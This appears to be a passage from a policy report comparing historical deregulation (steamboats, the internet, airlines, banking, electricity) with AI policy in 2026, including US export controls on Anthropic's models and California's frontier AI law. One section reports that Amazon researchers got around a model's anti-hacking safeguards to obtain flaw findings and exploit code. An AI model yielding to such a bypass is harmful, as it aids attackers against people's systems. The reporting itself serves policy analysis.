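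Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may have mattered more than the regulation. The research reached more people in 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's work. But when Langlois and colleagues tested 1848 and 1850 as alternative turning points, they found no sudden improvement. The timing fits the 1852 law better, though the new inspectors probably achieved more because the research had come first.

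### The gaps that remained

Boats that carried no passengers stayed under the 1838 system for many years. Politics also affected appointments. In *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter published in Scientific American, an engineer complained that the government had replaced qualified supervising inspectors with people who couldn't stop a steamboat's engines.

In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, probably killing more than 1,700 of the over 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons. One of its boilers had been badly repaired. The 1852 law already required inspectors to set a passenger limit and check the boilers. Lindsey blames corruption and fragmented enforcement more than weak rules. In 1871 Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service with uniform qualifications for its inspectors.

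Lindsey compares the 1838 law to SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024, because both left important details for later. The comparison is only partly fair, because the 1838 law left those details to inspectors whom the owners paid, while the California bill would have left them to a state agency and a new board. In that respect the bill was closer to the 1852 law, whose supervising inspectors began filling gaps with their own rules before the law took effect.

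Lindsey's objection to the bill's thresholds is stronger. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. One forecast put the cost of that much computing at about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. The agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the dollar one, so increasingly powerful models would have fallen outside the law as computing became cheaper.

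Outdated rules can also be too strict. In 1865 Britain required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited speeds to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Parliament was worried about steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons, but the same limits later applied to one-ton cars. Parliament did not raise the limit to fourteen miles an hour until 1896. Many people have blamed these laws for Britain's late start in the car industry, although Lindsey does not try to prove the connection.

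### Light rules for the early internet

In the late 1990s the U.S. government made three decisions that favored internet businesses. The first was Section 230, part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If a user posts a false accusation, the victim can sue the user but generally not the site. The site can also remove some posts without becoming liable for the rest.

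The second was a 1997 White House policy statement, *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It said that private companies should lead the internet's development and that governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions.

The third was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. For three years it stopped states and cities from adding taxes on internet access or taxing online commerce more heavily than other commerce. Congress later made the ban permanent. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) calls the ban needless favoritism and argues that Amazon would almost certainly have flourished without it. But the act didn't exempt online purchases from ordinary sales taxes. Online retailers got a larger advantage from a 1992 Supreme Court ruling, which kept states from making distant sellers collect those taxes.

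The early internet was lightly regulated, but some laws still applied. Fraud was illegal online, and the government brought a major antitrust case against Microsoft. The FCC had deliberately kept telephone-style regulation away from data services. *The Effect of Regulation on Broadband Markets* (Hazlett and Wright, 2016) quotes the agency's description of a "thirty-year tradition of 'unregulating'" that market. But most early users reached the internet through an ordinary phone call, and phone companies had to connect calls to any internet provider. Regulation of the telephone network therefore helped keep the unregulated internet business open to newcomers.

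### Did light rules cause the growth?

Seven of the world's ten most valuable companies are American technology firms, according to a Cato Institute essay that gives light regulation much of the credit. The essay also stresses the role of immigrants in founding and running these companies, and a commentary in The Hill adds plentiful venture capital. The United States had all three at once, along with a huge domestic market, and there was no similar American market with strict internet rules to compare it with, so its success can't show how much each one contributed.

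The best quantitative evidence concerns DSL, a way of sending internet data over telephone lines. Phone companies had to share their lines with competing internet providers, while cable companies, which sold a similar service, did not. The FCC effectively lifted the sharing rules in two steps, in 2003 and 2005. *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation* (Hazlett and Anil, 2008) found that by the end of 2006 DSL had about 65 percent more subscribers than it would have had if the earlier trend had continued, a difference of 8 to 10 million households.

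That suggests the sharing rules had been holding DSL back. A phone company has less reason to improve and advertise a service if its rivals can use the same lines. But demand for a new product often accelerates anyway, so later growth can exceed the early trend even without a rule change. The number of subscribers also doesn't show whether they got better prices or faster connections. And because DSL started with rules that were later removed, it is only indirect evidence about technologies that never had them.

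Evidence from other countries supports the opposite conclusion. In 2009 the FCC commissioned a study from Harvard's Berkman Center. Harvard Law School's *Berkman broadband study stresses open access* reports the study's finding that sharing rules had helped other countries achieve wider, faster and cheaper broadband. Critics quoted in MediaPost's *Berkman Center Stands By Broadband Proposals* replied that the study had left out subsidies, geography and competition between separate networks. The center then reviewed 57 studies and stood by its conclusion.

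Both findings could be correct. Many American homes could choose between a phone company and a cable company, so competition could survive without rules requiring companies to share their networks. In a country with only one good network, sharing may be the only way to get competition.

### The owner of the last mile

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 mainly covered telephones, broadcasting and cable. Digital technology let calls and video travel over the same wires, and Congress hoped that companies would enter one another's markets. But a newcomer to local phone service needed help from the company it wanted to compete with.

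Suppose an established phone company has a million customers and a newcomer has a thousand. If the established company refuses to connect the two networks, the newcomer's customers can call only one another. Forcing it to connect solves only part of the problem. If it leases a line to the newcomer for $22 a month and sells its own phone service for $25, a newcomer that matches that price has $3 left for every other expense.

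The Act therefore made established phone companies connect with their rivals and lease them parts of their networks. The Cato Institute's *A Clash of Regulatory Paradigms* recounts how the FCC later retreated from this policy under pressure from the courts. In 2004 an appeals court overturned most of the leasing rules.

Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) summarizes the long-term result as "scale won." Mergers have put much of the old AT&T back together, and a couple of companies now dominate cable. The 1982 breakup of AT&T had worked better for long-distance calls, whose prices fell, partly because the companies that took over the local lines couldn't at first sell long-distance service and so had little to gain by favoring one long-distance company over another. The 1996 Act instead relied on line owners to serve companies that were trying to take their customers.

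Brookings sees a similar danger in AI, which depends on layers of chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company that controls one layer could favor its own products in the next. Brookings wants an expert agency to guarantee fair access to essential layers before governing AI's other effects. The DSL evidence is a reason for caution about this guarantee, since companies may invest less in a layer they have to share.

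### Costs that appeared later

Critics of light internet regulation argue that platforms grew partly by leaving other people to bear the harm they caused. Brookings compares the platforms to factories that left the public to clean up their pollution, and lists lost privacy, misinformation and effects on children among the harms. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users after Facebook had repeatedly assured regulators that it protected privacy.

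Section 230 had little to do with that scandal, which resulted more from the lack of a general federal privacy law. Section 230 matters more for fraud, because a platform that carries a scammer's posts is usually not liable for them. The victim has to find the scammer, who may be abroad. The evidence of harm to children is harder to judge, because researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in teenagers' mental health problems comes from social media.

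Concentration also took time to develop. Google and Facebook began as small challengers that could reach users through open networks. Brookings argues that they later protected themselves by buying other companies and favoring their own services.

These harms were easier to overlook than a boiler explosion, which killed many people at once. In 2015 more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans thought technology companies were good for the country, according to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*. Opinion later changed, but waiting for evidence had not made agreement easier, and the parties wanted opposite reforms. Democrats wanted to narrow Section 230 in ways that would lead platforms to remove more content, while many Republicans thought platforms were already removing too much.

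Defenders of light rules reply that laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already cover much of the harm. The Cato Institute essay adds that early rules are likely to be wrong and tend to protect large companies, which can afford to comply. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the urge to legislate for new technology is often stronger than the case for doing so. The steamboat rules that Congress had to repeal support this warning about early rules. But general law was not enough for steamboats either, since the threat of lawsuits and manslaughter charges did not make boilers measurably safer.

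### Which parts of AI resemble a boiler?

Most uses of AI resemble a website more than a boiler. If a chatbot writes a poor summary or recipe, the damage is small, and the user can correct it or try another product. Governments can regulate the riskier uses individually. The Spectator Australia points out that no country needed a Department of Electricity. Building codes cover the wiring in houses, and product rules cover toasters. The internet's record suggests also watching for slower harms, especially to people other than the paying customer.

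The most capable models resemble boilers in other ways. Their developers don't fully understand how they work, a serious failure could be sudden, and customers can't inspect them. Companies also compete to be first, as steamboat captains did.

But AI has no equivalent of the 1852 pressure test. Inspectors could check in an afternoon whether a boiler held 150 pounds of pressure, whereas no short test covers everything a general-purpose model might do. Lindsey reports that OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 missed many abilities that emerged after its release. An AI inspector with the same independence and legal powers as a steamboat inspector would therefore have a much harder job.

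Learning from accidents would also be harder with AI. About sixteen steamboats exploded in 1852 alone, so a few years were enough to show whether the new law was working. Severe AI failures might be too rare for that, and a single one could harm far more people than were aboard the *Sultana*, including many who had never used AI. Inspectors could also keep a dangerous boat in port by refusing it a certificate, but nobody can reliably take back copies of an AI model once its developer lets people download it.

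A single model can belong to both categories, since it might help one person write a cover letter and another break into a hospital's computers. Rules for particular uses can deal with many ordinary harms, but they come too late if the danger is an ability that anyone can use as soon as the model is public.

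## Which conditions separated the successes from the crises?

No single condition separates the good results from the bad, but deregulation usually worked when governments removed controls on prices or market entry, customers had a real alternative, and an independent agency could still stop dangerous conduct. The worst crises came when other people bore much of the loss, one failure could spread, and nobody with the power to intervene did so in time.

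### Eleven episodes compared

In the table below, "losses" means losses from failures and bad decisions. It leaves out the wages and subsidies that some groups gave up when a reform worked as planned.

| Episode | Result | Rule removed | Could rivals enter? | Who bore the losses? | Could a failure spread or be irreversible? | Did a capable safety supervisor remain? | How soon did mistakes show? |
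|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 1978 | Large gains | Fares and routes | Yes, except at some hubs | Airlines, creditors and retirees | Fatal but contained crashes | Yes, the FAA | Quickly, in fares |
| Railroads, 1980 | Large gains | Most freight rates | Rarely, though trucks competed | Mostly the railroads | Contained derailments | Yes, track inspectors | Within a few years |
| Branch banking, 1970s–1990s | Gains | Limits on branches | Yes | Owners, then the deposit insurer | Yes, through bank runs | Yes, bank examiners | Within a few years |
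| Nuclear plant sales, 1999–2007 | Gains so far | Cost-based prices | Yes, other power plants | Owners, up to a legal limit | Yes, in a meltdown | Yes, resident inspectors | At once, except meltdown risk |
| Cable television, 1984 | Disappointing | Local price controls | Rarely | Subscribers | No | None needed | Quickly, in bills |
| Savings and loans, 1980–1982 | Crisis | Capital and investment limits | Yes | Mostly taxpayers | Yes, through bidding for deposits | No | After years of hidden losses |
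| Derivatives, 2000 | Part of a crisis | Oversight of private contracts | Yes | Shareholders, then public rescuers | Yes, between firms | No | After about eight years |
| State mortgage laws, 2004 | Part of a crisis | State limits on loan terms | Yes | Borrowers and investors | Yes, through house prices | Yes, with few binding rules | When house prices fell |
| California electricity, 1998 | Crisis | Wholesale price controls | Too slowly | Utilities, then the state | Yes, across the grid | Yes, but slow to act | After two years |
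| Texas electricity, 2002 | Deadly blackout | Retail price and entry controls | Yes | Mostly customers | Yes, across the grid | No binding winter standard | Only in rare freezes |
| Boeing certification, 2009 | Two crashes | Some direct FAA control | One established rival | Passengers, then Boeing | Yes, in every plane of the model | Yes, but poorly informed | Only after a crash |

### Which rule, and which rivals?

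A useful first test is what kind of rule was removed. Congress ended price controls on airlines and railroads, but for savings and loans, Congress and regulators relaxed capital requirements and investment limits. The kind of rule matters more than the industry, since branch banking deregulation was also financial and went well. States let good banks compete for more customers and left their capital requirements in place.

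*Financial liberalizations booms and crashes* (Grimm, Schularick and Verner, 2026) supports this distinction with a larger sample, a database of banking rules in 18 advanced economies since World War II. Only reforms that directly let banks lend more led to a boom and bust. After such a reform, national output rose for two to four years but on average fell back to its earlier trend, and the risk of a financial crisis increased.

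Branch banking may have had a drawback as well. Mian, Sufi and Verner's *How do Credit Supply Shocks Affect the Real Economy?* found that states that had deregulated their banks more had faster credit growth during the 1980s and a sharper boom and bust. But Kroszner and Strahan's *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry* reports that state employment growth became steadier after reforms that let banks cross state lines. A typical state's employment growth differed from its expected rate by about 1.4 percentage points before those reforms and about 0.6 points afterward. Letting banks branch within a state had no such steadying effect.

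Both findings could be right. A bank that operates in several states can keep lending when one of them has a bad year, but that doesn't protect anyone from a nationwide credit boom.

Cable television posed no risk of catastrophe, and Congress removed only price controls, but bills still went up because most towns had one cable company. Rose describes research by Gregory Crawford suggesting that customers gained more when satellite and telephone companies began selling television than they had from price controls. The controls usually lowered bills but also seem to have reduced quality and investment.

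Customers seem to need a real alternative to benefit from deregulation, whether or not it comes from a new company. Railroad rates fell even though hardly anyone could build a second line. Many shippers could use trucks or another existing railroad. When customers have no alternative, a company can keep the savings, as many power plant owners did when their generating costs fell.

Competition did not make companies safer by itself, and it made the savings and loan crisis worse.

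### Who pays, and who can step in?

Owners have more reason to be careful when they will bear at least part of the losses. Legal limits on liability or deposit insurance protected the owners of nuclear plants and branch banks, but they still had a lot to lose. Boeing also had a lot to lose, but that did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Bearing the loss seems to help most when it would come soon and the owners have enough money to cover it.

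*Financial Liberalization, Debt Mismatch, Allocative Efficiency, and Growth*, by Rancière and Tornell, reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model. In the model, freeing finance can increase growth and preserve discipline if companies may raise outside money only through ordinary debt. Discipline breaks down if they can also sell option-like promises without collateral. AIG's swaps fit that description fairly well, because the company collected fees in good years and owed large sums only in a bad one.

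Nuclear power had the most severe possible failure of the eleven cases and still did well, so a reform can succeed even when the worst possible outcome is severe. Cable had no such risk, and its results were disappointing but not a crisis. The possibility that a failure will spread mainly determines how bad the worst outcome can be. Claiming much more would be circular, since people often call a failure a crisis precisely because it spread.

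In every success where a failure could kill people or spread, a supervisor outside the company had the power to inspect it and stop any problems found. Such a supervisor looks close to necessary, though the evidence is only four cases. It is clearly not sufficient, since Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank both had one. *Financial liberalization and bank risk taking*, a study of banks in developed and developing countries, found that official supervision was effective only in the developing ones.

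It is also too easy to call a supervisor incapable after a disaster. A fairer test, which can be applied beforehand, is whether inspectors can see the evidence without relying on the company and can stop the company without risking their own pay or career. The inspectors who work at nuclear plants pass this test, but the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA did not.

Supervisors also have to keep up with the companies they oversee. Rose describes how Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, gave companies a strong incentive to cut costs. Some of them also cut quality, so Ofgem added quality targets to its next set of rules. American bank regulators adapted more slowly when banks moved risks off their books and out of the regulators' sight. Mont Pelerin Review argues that the Dodd–Frank Act similarly pushed risk toward hedge funds, money market funds and other companies outside ordinary bank regulation.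 That sector now holds nearly half of the world's financial assets.

Early warnings help only if someone acts on them, and officials responsible for the Texas grid and the savings and loans had years of warning.

### What the worst crises had in common

The savings and loans, the derivatives market and the Texas grid had the same four weaknesses. People outside the companies bore much of the loss, a failure could spread, no supervisor had both the power and the will to prevent it, and the worst damage came years after the decision that allowed it. The 2004 mortgage exemption nearly fits this pattern, but federal examiners remained, though they had few binding rules to enforce.

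Correcting one of these weaknesses can make a large difference. The savings banks faced the same squeeze as the savings and loans, but a stricter supervisor helped them fare much better.

California had a different problem. Its mistakes appeared within two years, but buyers had too few suppliers and little protection from those suppliers. So avoiding the combination above doesn't guarantee a good result, though it does seem to make a very expensive failure less likely.

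### How much can a quiet record prove?

Suppose a permissive policy brings the country $50 billion a year more than a stricter one, but adds a small yearly chance of a disaster that costs $5 trillion. The two policies break even if the added chance is 1 percent, because 1 percent of $5 trillion is $50 billion.

Now suppose the permissive policy runs for twenty years without a disaster, and that the risk under the stricter policy would have been negligible. If the yearly chance of disaster were 14 percent, twenty quiet years would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20). The record therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only yearly chances above about 14 percent. At 14 percent, the expected loss would be $700 billion a year, fourteen times the gain. It would take about 300 quiet years to rule out every yearly chance above 1 percent at the same confidence level.

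The 14 percent figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, and twenty quiet years are some evidence of a lower risk. Someone who initially thought yearly chances of 0.5 percent and 3 percent were equally likely should, after twenty quiet years, lower the probability of the 3 percent figure from 50 to about 38 percent. The average weighted by the updated probabilities would still be about 1.4 percent a year, above the break-even point.

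A record without disasters doesn't prove that the policy is dangerous either. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1 percent, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, and the stricter policy wastes $45 billion. When disasters are too rare to count, useful evidence has to come from tests and from smaller failures that could lead to a large one. Hausman used this kind of evidence to study nuclear plants.

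### The cost of waiting

Too much caution can cost as much as a crisis, but the losses are harder to see. Rose cites an estimate by Lucas Davis and Lutz Kilian that price caps on natural gas cost the United States an average of $3.6 billion a year (in 2000 dollars) from 1950 to 2000. That adds up to about $180 billion, somewhat more than the total cost of the savings and loan failures.

Regulation can also delay new products. Rose describes research attributing delays in cellular phones and voicemail to the FCC. A new American drug takes an average of eight to twelve years and around $1 billion to research and test, which may discourage companies from developing drugs for rare diseases or poor patients. Reviews also tend to take longer after a well-publicized problem with an earlier drug, perhaps because officials react to visible harm and patients who die waiting for a drug rarely make the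 news.

Even in finance, some evidence favors accepting the risk of a crisis. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found that heavily repressed financial systems tended to be better developed after liberalization, even if a banking crisis followed, but this was not true in countries with milder controls.

Grimm and colleagues calculate that liberalization is worthwhile on balance unless people's coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much they dislike uncertain income, is above 7.2. Someone at that level would give up about 3.4 percent of their income to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 percent of it. The economists call 7.2 moderately high, so many people would presumably find liberalization worthwhile.

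In the $5 trillion example, a five-year delay to a technology worth $50 billion a year would cost $250 billion. The delay is worth it if it lowers the total chance of the disaster by more than 5 percentage points. It won't lower that chance if nobody uses the time to learn about the danger or prepare for it.

### Should adoption be slow if the damage may be irreversible?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) uses an economic model to argue for adopting a new technology gradually. In the model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some of the industries that have switched cannot go back. Each year without evidence of harm makes it less likely that the technology is harmful, so adoption should begin in the industries where harm would be smallest and extend to others as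 confidence grows.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an industry should switch to a new technology once the extra output it would gain now exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That expected loss is the current chance of a disaster, times the chance that the industry could not switch back, times everything it would lose from then on.

In their worked example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and the harm would take an average of twenty years to appear. If it did, half of the industries that had switched would be unable to switch back, with yearly damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent. After twenty years without harm, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8 percent, but by their formula only about 3 percent of industries should have switched. Full adoption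 takes about forty years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost sixty years. In the model, faster improvement favors slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster improvement also moves more of the benefit into the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This result depends on the damage being larger than the benefit. Where the damage would be small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

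These timetables are illustrations rather than forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. They also assume that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so there is initially no loss from waiting. If it began 50 percent better and improved by 2.6 percent a year, every industry would switch in a little under thirty years under the same formula.

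Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. Riskier industries might also adopt it before safer ones. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could harm democracy while raising a social media company's profits. A single tax on every user of the technology would slow adoption but could not change that order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk industries adopt freely while keeping the technology out of the riskiest ones until it has proved relatively safe.

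In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology's danger becomes known over time even if nobody uses it. Gans (2024) questions this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, pointing out that some harms appear only in real use. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short test and still change how millions of people behave.

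A simple version of Gans's model shows why being able to stop matters. Suppose a technology brings $1 billion of benefit a year but has a 30 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does $4 billion of damage a year. Using it for one year loses $0.2 billion on average (1 − 0.3 × 4). But if a year of full use reveals whether it is harmful, people can stop if it is, and there is a 70 percent chance that they can continue safely and gain $1 billion in the second year. The expected result over the two years is then a gain of $0.5 billion. If nobody can stop using the technology, the expected result is a loss of $0.4 billion.

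The case for fast adoption is much stronger when people can reverse it. Gans finds that a little early use can sometimes be worthwhile even when they can't, because people learn from it. But Gans assumes that a warning comes in time to be useful. That is reasonable for a bad tutoring program, which a school can stop using, but much less so for an AI model that anyone can download or a harm whose first visible sign is a catastrophe.

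Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions can fail too. They assume that wider use doesn't make a disaster more likely, but acknowledge that early adoption might raise the risk or teach people how to use the technology safely. They also accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

### The limits of comparing episodes

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and eleven episodes can cover at most eleven of them. Even counting eleven separate episodes overstates the evidence, because the derivatives law and the mortgage exemption contributed to the same crisis. With so few cases, judging one supervisor differently could change which conditions look necessary.

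Those judgments also depend on hindsight. The savings and loans failed, which makes their examiners' weaknesses easy to find. If few nuclear plant owners had wanted to run their reactors safely, the same resident inspectors might look inadequate.

Most episodes, California's especially, had several causes at once, and nobody can work out from eleven cases how much each one mattered.

A small difference in the rules can also be decisive. In a table of broad conditions, California's electricity market would look almost the same as the one covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, but prices stayed much lower in the eastern market. Rose describes research comparing the two. Companies in both markets used their market power, but many power plant owners in the eastern market also had to supply households at fixed prices, so they gained less from expensive wholesale power.

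Famous episodes are also a biased sample. People study the savings and loans because they failed and the airlines because they changed so much, while reforms that had little effect get less attention. So the table can't show how often a law like the one on derivatives leads to a crisis.

Larger datasets, such as the one Grimm and colleagues use, reduce this problem because they include reforms that nobody remembers. These datasets work well for studying lending and economic growth, which researchers can measure every year, but much less well for studying a disaster that has never happened.

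## How permissive is AI policy at the end of 2026?

The written rules for AI in the United States are permissive, but companies can't easily predict how officials will treat the most capable models. A company needs no license to build a model, and no federal law requires it to test the model for catastrophic dangers. But in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to withdraw two models three days after their release. The European Union has more binding rules, but companies can read them before building a model.

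### From repeal to voluntary review

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. The order had been fairly modest. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, counts only two main categories of regulation in the order, covering AI and cloud computing companies.

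Some Republicans in Congress then tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the proposal from a larger bill. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed it.

In December 2025 Trump tried another approach. He signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president can't repeal state AI laws, so they remain in force unless a court blocks them, Congress overrides them or the states change them.

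The next order dealt with a specific danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It helps if defenders get such a model before attackers do. A hospital, for example, could use it to find and repair flaws in its software before a criminal used the same model to break into its computers.

Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It lets a developer ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model." The developer can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners, which might include companies that run power grids or banks. The director of the National Security Agency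 decides which models are covered, using a classified test of the models' hacking ability.

An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days for the review, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The public may still wait longer than the order's 30 days, because those days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else.

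The order sets no penalty for a company that stays out. It also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

### Why Anthropic withdrew two models

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods or technical information abroad without a license. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

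Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public on June 9 with strong safeguards against hacking, and had given Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both products for everyone.

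The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that information from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and officials could reasonably have worried that a minor way around the safeguards would lead to a more serious one.

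The Commerce Department exempted some trusted American organizations from the Mythos restriction on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Both models returned on July 1, though Mythos was available only to approved organizations. DW reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks in his letter ending the restrictions. The company had also trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but blocks harmless programming requests more often.

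The legal basis for the June 12 letter was new in several ways. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers learned in training). The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the opposite view of cloud software, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

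An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. A ruling would have shown companies how far this power extends, but the government lifted the controls within three weeks.

### Is voluntary review really licensing?

OpenAI faced the same pressure in a milder form. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

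The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although no single one does. A company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will think hard before refusing a request. Testimony from the administration supports this reading. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, answered that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models," according to S&P Global (2026).

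The administration rejects the idea that it is licensing AI. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with the current administration's, which it describes as working closely with industry. It says this cooperation can provide both the fast innovation and the protection against new security threats that the country needs. The fact sheet adds that the administration does not pick winners and losers.

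Kessler told the House hearing that the action against Anthropic rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call." Kessler also said that letters of this kind don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licenses. That lets the government act quickly in an emergency but removes a check on mistakes.

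The pressure on the few companies at the frontier can fairly be called licensing, but an applicant for an ordinary license can read the standard, submit an application and appeal a refusal. An airline that wanted a new route in 1970 had a poor chance of getting it, but it had a public statute, a formal proceeding and a right to go to court. As far as outsiders can tell, an AI developer has none of these under the voluntary framework.

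The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could abuse so much discretion, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model or delaying a company whose competitor has friends in the White House. These examples are hypothetical, and the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But Anthropic was also fighting the Defense Department in court at the time over being designated a supply chain risk, so the possibility of retaliation was hard to dismiss. Published criteria would have protected the company and also spared the government that suspicion.

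Technology companies had expected a different approach from this administration. By the end of June, some people in the industry were yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

### What outsiders know about the framework

The White House said in August that it had finished the voluntary framework but would not publish it. An official explained that the government doesn't have to publicize everything that is unclassified (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials reviewed the final version with a larger group of companies, which agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

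Most of what outsiders know comes from people at those meetings. Their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describe a framework for closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, without a clear definition of either. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their employees' access and log everyone who used it.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download, and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. This exemption is the most permissive part of current federal policy. The government can ask a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, as it did with Fable, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. One argument for the exemption is that open models help researchers and small companies that can't afford to build their own.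 But a developer could apparently avoid the review of a dangerous model by releasing it as an open model.

In September another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework has no standard for reporting incidents publicly. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework, an earlier draft order and other documents. It also wants to know the legal authority for the reviews, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models."

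Some secrecy makes sense, because if the government published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which flaws worry officials most. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts this but points out that export rules have handled the problem for decades. For example, the government published the encryption key length that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by naming the abilities that trigger a review.

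De Mooy also wants the review to end in automatic permission unless the government names a legal power to continue it. A fixed deadline would be a small burden on a developer, which can plan a launch around a 30-day review. An open-ended review is a much greater burden, because neither the company nor its customers can commit to a date. The shutdown in June also hurt hospitals, banks and universities that had done nothing wrong. They relied on the models and discovered that a government letter could cut off an important supplier overnight.

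### What three states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law on frontier models already in force. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

Such a company must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in certain ways, such as through a model's help with a biological weapon. The company must also publish a report on each new frontier model, summarize for the state the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious safety incidents. It may not punish employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

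These are mostly disclosure rules. Each company writes its own plan, and California neither limits how risky a model can be nor approves models before release. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its plan. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

A separate California law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued over that law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and force the company to speak. A federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

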